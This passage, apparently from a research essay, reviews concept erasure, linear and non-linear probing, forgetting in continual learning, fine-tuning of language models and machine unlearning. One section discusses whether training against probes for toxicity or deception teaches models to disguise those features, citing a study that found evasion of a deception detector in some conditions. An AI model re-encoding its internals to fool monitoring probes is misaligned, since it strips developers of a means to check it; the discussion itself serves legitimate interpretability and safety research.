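|---|---|---|
| Red square | 10% | −1.6 |
| Blue square | 40% | −0.4 |
| Red circle | 40% | 0.4 |
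| Blue circle | 10% | 1.6 |

Red and blue tiles now have the same average, zero, so a linear probe fitted by minimising its loss assigns each colour a probability of 50%. A non-linear probe still identifies colour perfectly because the four positions are distinct. A fixed threshold at zero is 80% accurate, because shape predicts colour that well. The edit created this non-linear encoding of colour without any network learning it. If a non-linear probe outperforms a linear one after linear erasure, that is therefore not evidence that the original network encoded the attribute non-linearly.

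Removing colour from these tiles completely would do more damage than linear erasure, which keeps shape perfectly readable. If the activations are independent of colour, any output computed from them must label the same share of red and blue tiles "circle", yet 80% of red tiles are circles and only 20% of blue ones are. Labelling half the tiles of each colour "circle" gets at least 30% of each colour wrong, and no other share does better, so full erasure limits accuracy on shape to 70%. Any method that completely erases an attribute correlated with the label will cause some loss.

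### The price of non-linear erasure

To hide an attribute from non-linear probes, the activations of its groups must overlap in distribution, not only on average. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) first applied a version of LEACE, then searched for a projection onto fewer dimensions in which the two genders had nearly the same distribution of activations. They measured the difference with a statistic that is zero only if the distributions are identical.

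On the biographies, non-linear probes identified gender with 99.4% accuracy before erasure, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. Keeping 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions lowered accuracy on gender to 55.9% and on profession from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping 50 lowered both to 54.1%. Blocking non-linear probes required removing more than 600 dimensions, whereas removing one blocked linear probes.

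That difference can arise even if BERT never stored gender in a complex code. Gender was readable to begin with, and biographies contain many details that correlate with it. Once the main direction is gone, a non-linear probe can still combine many weak clues. A projection can't remove those clues without also removing everything else in the same dimensions.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, used a small network instead of a projection. Their method, Obliviator, adds a penalty whenever a smooth function of the activations varies together with a smooth function of the attribute. In the hidden tile code (s, s·c), neither activation alone is correlated with colour, but their product is, so the method penalises this code. For a suitable family of functions, the penalty reaches zero only if the activations and the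 attribute are independent.

A second set of terms rewards the network for keeping information about the original activations, and about the task where labels are available. Obliviator alternates between training an encoder on this objective and selecting functions of the encoder's output that preserve useful information without restoring the attribute. The last traces of the attribute took longest to remove. In one test on the biographies, lowering the accuracy of gender predictions from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, while lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds.

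The loss in task accuracy depended heavily on how the attribute was related to the task. On tweets where race and sentiment were unrelated, cutting accuracy on race from 75% or more to 55% lowered accuracy on sentiment from 75.4% to 74.5%. In a sample skewed so that 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English, the same cut lowered accuracy on sentiment from 72.4% to 57.8%. One would expect this pattern from the arithmetic of the tiles, although a skewed sample also makes the dependence harder to estimate.

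Estimates of how much an eraser has removed also depend on how it is tested. Akbari and colleagues took the highest accuracy from ten non-linear probes and found that, even after the best earlier method, the probes could still predict attributes with accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance. When Saillenfest and Lemberger tested their own reimplementation of KRaM, one of those earlier methods, on the biographies, accuracy was only about 3 points above chance. Different probes could account for much of this gap.

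Of the results here, one of Akbari and colleagues' checks comes closest to showing that training can encode a feature in a form that is hard to read. They trained a deeper encoder on their objective in a single step, without the alternation. Their neural-network probes then identified gender no better than chance, while a support vector machine, which classifies points by their similarity to training examples, was right about 80% of the time. After a further step reduced the number of dimensions, the neural probes did about as well as the support vector machine. The encoder had kept the gender information but made it difficult for some non-linear probes to learn.

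The objective may explain why. It penalised readable gender, but it also rewarded the encoder for retaining information about the original activations, which included gender, and so gave it some incentive to keep that feature. The experiment is therefore a poor test of what happens to useless features, but it is relevant to features that are useful for the objective and penalised when readable.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) removes this conflict. An encoder produces erased activations z, and a decoder must reconstruct the original activations x from z and the attribute c. Because the decoder receives c separately, keeping c in z does not improve the reconstruction. A penalty on dependence between z and c then pushes the encoder to remove c from z.

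They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of c, then z contains as much information about x as any erased version could. Since the encoder computes z from x, the information that z contains about x is H(z), its entropy. Independence makes this equal to H(z | c). Given c, each z corresponds to exactly one x and each x to exactly one z, so

I(x; z) = H(z) = H(z | c) = H(x | c).

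The guarantee applies if training reaches those two conditions, which it may not. It also doesn't cover how easily a later classifier can use what remains. With the correlated tiles, z = s·c meets both conditions. It is independent of colour, because 80% of tiles of each colour have s = c, and multiplying it by c recovers shape. But a classifier that sees only z can predict shape no better than chance, although other codes that erase colour would allow 70% accuracy.

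On real biographies, this problem seems to be less severe. The table compares the methods on BERT's activations. Profession accuracy was about 80% before erasure, and the figures for Obliviator come from Simai and colleagues:

| Method | Probes it is meant to stop | Gender accuracy after | Profession accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Linear | chance | 77.3% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions | Non-linear | 55.9% | 65.5% |
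| Density matching, 50 dimensions | Non-linear | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | Non-linear | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | Non-linear | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | Non-linear | about 56% | about 74% |

The conditional autoencoder lost about 6 points of accuracy on profession, while Obliviator lost about 19 to 24. Much of the accuracy that earlier methods lost was therefore due to the methods themselves, not to gender being inseparable from profession. The studies used different probes and slightly different versions of the data, so small differences between rows mean little.

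### Whether to train on internal readings

Erasure methods aim to make an attribute unreadable, but people who monitor language models usually want to discourage a behaviour such as deception or toxicity while still being able to detect it. A probe on the activations could supply a training signal, because it may detect a problem that is not visible in the output. However, training could then make the probe fail without changing the behaviour.

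In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), Jan Wehner and Mario Fritz fine-tuned language models against probes for toxicity and measured how well probes could still detect it afterwards. The training could make the original probes less accurate, but newly trained probes again detected toxicity well. By the definitions used for the tiles, toxicity had moved or weakened, but it was not hidden from that kind of probe. Toxicity also remained easier to detect when the models learned from pairs of replies ranked by the probe's scores than when they were trained directly to satisfy a classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from preferences encourages a model to maintain its representation of toxicity. Their study was exploratory and covered a single behaviour, which a model can give up without losing much else.

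Some researchers nevertheless expect that using readings of a model's internals in training will teach the model to disguise the features being read, which would deprive developers of one of their few ways to check a model. Neel Nanda, who helped find the linear code in the Othello network, answered in 2026 that gradient descent takes the easiest route, so the result depends on whether an acceptable alternative solution exists. He argued that a model should behave well if doing so satisfies the penalty and is easier than building a disguise. Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, argued in the same year that an attempt to block a concept will fail if the training data require that concept.

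Nobody in the dispute denies that a network is under pressure to re-encode a variable if it needs that variable and is penalised whenever a probe can read it. They disagree about how often real training creates this situation and whether developers would notice. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), a study of language models trained under a penalty from a deception detector, found honest behaviour in some training conditions and evasion in others.

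The older experiments partly support Nanda's argument. Sentiment did not require race in Elazar and Goldberg's balanced data, and a new classifier of the same kind could read the race information that survived. Hiding a two-valued feature also takes more units than deleting it, which supports the argument too. But gradient descent moves in small steps from wherever the model starts, rather than comparing finished solutions and choosing the one that needs the fewest units. When a model already relies on a feature, a small change to how it encodes that feature may lower the penalty sooner than a new way of doing the task would.

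It can also be hard to predict which route is easiest, because a feature that looks unnecessary may be useful in ways the developers have not considered. Gender adds little to a description of someone's profession, but the encoder in Akbari and colleagues' single-step test kept it in a form that was harder to find. A developer who trains on a probe's readings would therefore need separate probes not used in training, including strong non-linear ones in case the feature is hidden.

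## What happens to a learned feature when it stops being useful

If a network learns to tell cats from dogs and then trains on cars and lorries, its accuracy on cats and dogs usually falls sharply unless the new training also rewards the old skill. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning is the field that tries to prevent it. If the resource arguments are right, the old features should stay in a residual network unless their space is needed, and should slowly fade in a plain network with weight decay. Training should not convert them into a complex code in either case.

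In the tile example, red and blue tiles keep arriving after colour has lost its value, but in most of the continual learning experiments the old images stop arriving. Some of the old images' features, such as fur or straight edges, may also help with the new classes, so a feature that survives may still be useful.

### Retraining only the output layer

Accuracy on an old task can fall because the activations have lost the features the task needs, or because the output weights no longer match those features. Researchers distinguish the two cases by freezing the network and training a new linear output layer on the old task's data. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) compares the accuracy of the best such layer before and after the network learns a new task, and calls the drop representation forgetting. If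 training only changed the order of the units, the old output layer would fail, but representation forgetting would be zero.

In one experiment, researchers divided CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks of ten classes each and trained a residual network on one task after another. Accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8% by the end of the tenth. A new linear output layer raised it to 64.8%, recovering over 70% of the lost accuracy. That layer would have missed any feature re-encoded in a non-linear form, so only the remaining gap of about 17 points could come from features that training had dropped, weakened or re-encoded in this way.

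Making the network four times as wide barely changed the accuracy of the old output layer, which ended at 21.2%. The new output layer, however, reached 70.5%. This fits the argument from limited width, because a wider network can learn new features while overwriting fewer old ones. But the new output layer also had more units as input.

In another experiment, Davari and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two tasks. After a residual network was trained on the second, its accuracy on the first had fallen from about 85% to 64%. With a new output layer trained on the last block's activations, accuracy fell by only 5.7 points, and probes on the early layers showed almost no loss. Earlier researchers had compared the last block's activations before and after the second task, using a similarity score that ignores rotation and overall scale, and got 0.22 out of 1. The activations had therefore changed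 a great deal but kept most of the information about the old classes. In a plain VGG-type network, probe accuracy at the last block fell by 6.1 points, so the difference in design mattered little over a training run of this length.

*Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection* (Gu, Shim and Shkurti, 2023) also found that a refitted output layer can do much better than the old one.

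The test can overstate what survived, because a new output layer may succeed by using features the network never used for the old task. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 without any pictures of aeroplanes. A new linear layer, trained on the network's activations to recognise all ten classes, still recognised 45.1% of aeroplanes, compared with 98.2% for a network trained on the full dataset. Features for birds and ships presumably helped the layer recognise aeroplanes.

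### Following single patterns from task to task

Class accuracy can stay high even if many individual features disappear. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus and colleagues study the forgetting of individual patterns. They trained residual networks on two tasks of five CIFAR-10 classes each, on two tasks of 20 Tiny ImageNet classes each, and on a sequence of ten 20-class Tiny ImageNet tasks.

They used ordinary training and three methods that reduce forgetting. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the network to keep giving its earlier outputs. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. DER++ mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into the new training. On CIFAR-10, the networks' own output layers had these accuracies:

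| Training method | First task, before the second | First task, after the second | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.3% | 66.9% | 96.4% |
| DER++ | 93.4% | 85.6% | 96.5% |
| LwF | 91.4% | 90.8% | 95.3% |
| EWC | 72.3% | 46.1% | 89.0% |

To track single patterns, Filus and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations after each task. This is a small network that converts the activations into a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are active for any image, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Because so few are active at once, each number tends to respond to one recurring pattern, such as penguins or brown, furry objects. Filus and colleagues call these patterns concepts, although the autoencoder finds them without labels and some are mixtures. They counted a concept as active if its number exceeded its average on at least 5% of the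 images.

They then kept the autoencoder fixed and gave it the activations that the same images produced after later training. A concept that was no longer active had seemingly been deleted. But if the activations had only moved, the old autoencoder would misread them, just as an old probe misreads the tile code after its two units trade places. To correct for this, Filus and colleagues fitted a linear map from the new activations h to the old ones,

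T(h) = Wh + b,

choosing W and b to minimise the squared difference on the old task's training images. They applied the map to test images and counted how many concepts became active again.

Ordinary training and EWC appeared to delete the largest share of concepts. The linear map recovered many of them, and with LwF on the two Tiny ImageNet tasks, almost none stayed missing. Over ten tasks, the number of missing concepts grew. The map still recovered many, though slightly fewer as training went on, except with LwF. For probes trained on the old activations, the map restored all of the accuracy with LwF and most of it with the other methods. Some information had therefore either disappeared or become unreadable to linear tools.

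Filus and colleagues also trained a linear classifier for each seemingly deleted concept, whether or not the map restored it, to predict from the new activations whether the concept had originally been present in an image. These predictions were better for networks trained with EWC than for those trained with DER++, even though EWC had lost 26 points of accuracy on the first CIFAR-10 task and DER++ only 8. A network's accuracy on an old task is therefore a poor guide to how many of its features survive.

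No concept met the criterion for being lost, an F1 score of zero, but that criterion is very strict. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, so it is zero only if the classifier finds no true cases. If a concept is present in 5% of images, guessing by coin toss gives an F1 of about 0.09. Finding no lost concepts is therefore weak evidence that nothing disappeared. One concept that Filus and colleagues illustrate had an F1 of 0.28 and a balanced accuracy of 75%, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the information about it was therefore no longer readable.

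In their last test, which bears most directly on complex codes, they replaced the linear map with a small three-layer neural network that could in principle have learned to undo a code like (s, s·c). If later training had re-encoded many concepts in this way, the non-linear map should have restored concepts that the linear one could not. It did slightly worse in most cases. It did better in only two, DER++ on CIFAR-10 and ordinary training on Tiny ImageNet, where it restored only one to three more concepts.

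This is evidence against simple non-linear codes, but not against more complex ones. Filus and colleagues note that a more powerful map, which they did not try, might recover more. The map also had to reproduce all the activations, so training put little pressure on it to decode a concept that accounted for little of their variation. Training a separate non-linear probe for each missing concept would have been a more sensitive test.

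### Why old features outlast their use

*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) offers an explanation for this persistence. It distinguishes shallow forgetting, which a new linear layer can repair, from deep forgetting, which it cannot. The theory covers classifiers close to neural collapse, where the representations of each class have shrunk almost to a point and the output weights line up with the class averages.

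In that state, the gradient changes activations only along the directions that separate the current classes. When Lanzillotta and colleagues switched a network to a new task, the average activations for the old classes soon had almost no component along those directions, just like those for classes the network had never seen. What remained of the old classes lay in directions that do not affect the output. The old features are therefore disconnected from the new task's loss, and only weight decay acts on them.

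How easily a linear probe can still separate two old classes depends on the distance between their averages relative to the scatter around them. Lanzillotta and colleagues measure this with

SNR = (squared distance between the averages) / (total variance of the two classes).

Let v = 1 − ηλ be the factor by which weight decay shrinks the leftover signal at each step, and let β measure how far apart the current classes are. After t steps, the squared distance between the old averages has shrunk in proportion to v²ᵗ, while the variance is proportional to β + v²ᵗ. Apart from constant factors, that gives

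SNR ≈ 1 / (β/v²ᵗ + 1).

With β = 0.1 and ηλ = 10⁻⁴, this expression starts at 0.91. It is 0.71 after 6,900 steps, when the signal has halved, and about 0.00001 after 69,000. Weight decay also counteracts this decline by keeping β from growing, since a large β makes the old signal harder to distinguish from the scatter. The theorem therefore predicts that the signal gradually weakens relative to the scatter from the current task, without any switch to a non-linear code.

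Mixing in even a few examples from old tasks prevented most deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took far more examples. Keeping the old classes apart lowers the loss even on a small sample, but many different output layers can classify that sample correctly, and most of them do worse on new images. Networks pretrained on a large general data set showed almost no deep forgetting, even with very few stored examples.

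Old features still change as a network learns new tasks. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, tracked how networks represented a fixed set of inputs while learning a series of tasks. The later stages of image networks changed most, but the coarse arrangement of the classes persisted. When Si and Qin held the old activations in place during training, the networks learned later tasks less well. So some of the change that makes an old output layer fail may be necessary for learning new tasks.

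### Fine-tuned language models

Language models usually get a long general training, then a shorter one for a particular use, called fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied how fine-tuning affects earlier abilities. They trained small language models to count a letter such as *a* in a string, then fine-tuned them to count *b* instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* occurred exactly once more than *a*, so a model could answer correctly by counting *a* and adding one.

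The fine-tuned models no longer gave the count of *a*, but linear probes could usually still recover it from their activations. At low learning rates, switching off just 5 to 15 units restored much of the old ability. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had added a thin "wrapper" around an intact ability.

However, the count of *a* was still useful in these models, because the shortcut depended on it. Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned models whose original weights they had compiled from a program, which made it easy to see which letters the models attended to. These models stopped attending to *a* only when the learning rate was high and the data contained no shortcut, so that the old count no longer helped. In the trained models, too, a higher learning rate could make the count of *a* harder to decode. Low learning rates are common in fine-tuning, so old features may often survive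 simply because the weights hardly move.

A more realistic test used models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then probed for twists and compared the results with those from a model never trained on stories with twists. None of the three fine-tuning methods removed a meaningful amount of information about twists at the lower learning rate, though they removed somewhat more at the higher one. With a little further training, the fine-tuned models also returned to writing twists faster than the comparison model learned to write them.

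Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined a more widely used method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text more likely relative to the other, while discouraging large departures from the original model. They applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer language model, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

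Yet the weights had barely changed: each set had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original values. Lee and colleagues had identified units whose outputs make toxic words more likely, and the output weights of those units were still there. Small changes across earlier layers had shifted the activations so that they triggered these units less strongly. Lee and colleagues describe the ability to produce toxic text as bypassed rather than removed. They suggest that the changes were small and widespread because training restrained the model from departing from the original, whereas Jain and colleagues had found localised changes.

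*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) later corrected part of this account. The study covered GPT-2 medium and three larger models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, the researchers set only the toxic units to their activations after DPO. This produced between 2.5% and 24% of the full drop in toxicity, so the weaker activation of these units explained only a small part of it.

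The rest came from slight shifts across all the units in the same kind of layer. After DPO, just over half of the units pushed the activations less towards toxicity and the others pushed them more, for a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues transferred the changes in all the units that reduced toxicity, the scores fell to between 0.14 and 0.28, compared with 0.19 to 0.25 after DPO itself. They also confirmed that the weights hardly changed in any of the four models. Their work thus corrects the earlier account of how the bypass works, but does not dispute the claim that training left the underlying machinery in place.

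These results don't settle what happens to a useless feature, because the toxicity feature may still be useful after DPO. A model trained to avoid toxic continuations can benefit from detecting when one is likely.

### Knowledge that seems to be gone

Machine unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as agents, divides the methods into those that change the weights, for instance by training the model to do worse on the unwanted material, and those that intervene while the model is running. Methods of the second kind leave the weights unchanged and may suppress an answer while leaving the representation behind it intact.

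For image networks, there is a clear standard of comparison: a network trained from the beginning without the unwanted class. Yong and colleagues applied seven unlearning methods to a classifier that was supposed to forget aeroplanes, then trained a new linear layer on all ten classes:

| Network | Aeroplanes, own output | Aeroplanes, new layer | Other classes, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
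| Retrained without aeroplanes | 0% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 49.4% | 85.2% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 54.2% | 23.9% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| POUR-D | 0% | 70.2% | 96.5% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

With the last four methods, the network's own output almost never identified an aeroplane, but a new linear layer recognised far more of them than one did in the retrained network. Those networks still encoded much of the information linearly. Boundary Shrink and UNSIR came closer to the retrained network, but they damaged performance on the other classes.

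SCRUB is the exception, because it matched the retrained network almost exactly on this test and left the other classes intact. But its activations for aeroplanes were less similar to those of retrained networks (a similarity score of 0.52) than retrained networks' activations were to each other (0.80). This difference does not necessarily mean that any knowledge of aeroplanes remained. However, a linear layer would score low whether SCRUB had removed the class or re-encoded it non-linearly, and Yong and colleagues did not try non-linear probes.

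Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge from language models or only makes it harder to reach, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* After unlearning, they trained the models further on some of the facts targeted for removal, then tested them on other targeted facts that could not be guessed from the first set. Any improvement on the second set had to come from information still in the weights. Accuracy on that set returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

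That figure applies to knowledge from the models' original training. In many evaluations, researchers instead teach a model new facts by fine-tuning and then try to remove them. Deeb and Roger found signs that such evaluations overstate how robust unlearning is. In image networks, Yong and colleagues link leftover differences in the activations to faster relearning of the forgotten class.

### Why a quick return points to a disconnected feature

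Similar reasoning applies to facts stored in a model's weights and features of its input, though the two are different. If knowledge returns after a little training, whatever blocked it must have been easy to undo. The tiles show why a disconnected feature is easy to reconnect. Suppose colour has become useless and the network must then learn to flag red tiles. Its output weights start at zero, so it gives every tile a probability of ½.

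If the activations are (s, c), colour is disconnected but still in a linear code. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight on c is the average of

(predicted probability − correct answer) × c.

For a red tile this is (½ − 1) × 1 = −½, and for a blue tile it is (½ − 0) × (−1) = −½. Every tile moves the weight in the same direction, so the network starts to recover colour at the first step.

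If the activations are (s, s·c), the gradient for each output weight averages exactly zero because the contributions from circles and squares cancel. Training the output layer alone will therefore never recover colour. The network must first form a unit that combines the two activations, or change the earlier layers that produce them.

A disconnection would also explain why retraining a network on some unlearned facts restores others. If unlearning weakened one connection that many facts share, repairing it for a few of them repairs it for all. This would not happen if the network had re-encoded each fact in its own complex form, because learning to decode one fact would not help decode the others.

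Quick recovery does not prove that a feature was disconnected, though. A weakened or moved feature would also return quickly, because a linear layer can decode it. A simple non-linear code that many facts share, such as an XOR with one common bit, might too, since a single extra ReLU unit could decode all of them. Brief training could hardly undo a deeply scrambled code, such as the parity of eight bits among 64, because the gradient gives almost no guidance. To distinguish the remaining possibilities, researchers would have to compare linear and non-linear probes on the unlearned model before training it further.
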